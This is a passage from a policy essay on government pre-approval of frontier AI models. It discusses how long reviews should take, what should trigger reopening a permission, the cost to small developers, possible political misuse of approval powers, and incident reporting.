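The measure covers tasks, mostly in software, whose answers testers can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that models did worse on tasks that required judgement. For example, METR staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. A model with a time horizon 32 times as long is not necessarily 32 times as capable or as dangerous.

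These figures, including the 1.8-fold increase in capability over three months, describe the best models in the field at each date. The model under review stays the same as long as the developer doesn't change its weights, so a regulator can finish a careful three-month review even when the field is moving fast.

The world around a model changes during a long review. A model that stood out at the start of an 18-month review would probably be unremarkable by the end, and refusing permission might then achieve little. Other developers may also have produced better tools for the same model, so the review's tests could understate what it can do. Attackers will have had more time to develop jailbreaks, which makes old evidence about safeguards less reliable.

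An AI developer also loses more from a wait than a reactor operator does. If the developer's model will lead the market for five months, a 30-day review takes up a fifth of that time, whereas an 18-month review takes up only 2.5% of the life of a reactor that runs for 60 years. The regulator can shorten the final review by doing most of the work earlier. If it has already approved the developer's test methods and followed the results during training, it may need only a few days at the end. Even a 30-day review causes no delay if the developer needs that time for its own tests.

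A long-lasting permission is a bigger problem than a long review. Fixed expiry dates suit AI badly because a year could bring very large changes or, for a rarely used model, none that matter. The regulator could instead reopen a permission after specified events, such as the discovery of a jailbreak that defeats most safeguards, or a much higher test score when the model uses new tools. The British graphite reactors had a limit of this kind, tied to the heat they produced.

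### Arguments against prior permission

One objection to licensing is that it favours large companies. A $20 million review would add 2% to the cost of a $1 billion project but 40% to the cost of a $50 million one. Established developers can also help write the standards, and may design them around methods they already use. A ban on publishing the weights of powerful models would hurt small companies that build products on other people's models.

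Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting smaller developers. California imposes its heaviest duties only on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. But an exemption based on revenue could also exempt a small company that finds a cheaper way to train a dangerous model. Basing it on capability would be safer, although the regulator would then have to test some small developers' models at public expense.

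Critics also point to the benefits that people lose while they wait. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, and that security staff use the capability in question every day to protect computer systems. Shutting down the model took it away from defenders as well as attackers. Supporters of permission stages can reply that a short review only postpones most benefits, while some harms are permanent. This argument is reasonable for a better writing assistant, but less convincing for a model that finds security flaws or helps doctors, because somebody may come to harm during the delay.

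A limited release can recover some of those benefits. Anthropic first gave Mythos 5 to companies that would use it to find and repair flaws, before attackers had anything equivalent. But whoever chooses the first users has a good deal of power.

The events of 2026 most directly support the objection that governments could misuse permission for political ends. The James Madison Institute argues that a government can extract concessions, including over what a model may say, when a developer needs its approval to earn revenue. Conner gives the example of a president who secretly lets the Republican Party, but not the Democrats, use a new model before an election. The president could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested. Neither Conner nor the institute shows that any of this has happened, but because the rules are secret, outsiders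 could not easily find out if it did.

Abolishing the framework would not remove this danger, because the government blocked Fable 5 with export powers that it already had. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in June that the voluntary programme had in practice become compulsory pre-approval. A statute could restrain the government more than the present arrangement does by setting criteria in advance, requiring written reasons and giving the developer a quick appeal to a court. The tests could stay classified. Tech Policy Press suggests a public threshold, based on computing power or capability, so that developers would at least know whether the government will review their model.

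The law should also settle what happens if the regulator does not answer. Treating silence as refusal would let an administration punish a company by doing nothing, but treating it as approval could let a dangerous model through when the regulator is understaffed. For a model that stays on the developer's servers, the law could allow release after 30 days of silence, since the regulator could still order the developer to switch it off. Publishing the weights of a model above the danger threshold should require explicit approval.

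Some critics of the present system want better information before any licensing. After the summer's incidents, Mackenzie Arnold, managing director for US law and policy at the legal research organisation LawAI, called voluntary reports insufficient. Arnold wants mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate, and more visibility into how developers use models internally. These measures would give a government less power over any single release than licensing would, but they would supply evidence that a permissioning regime needs. However, a report on the PyPI attack would have arrived after the 15 systems had installed the package.
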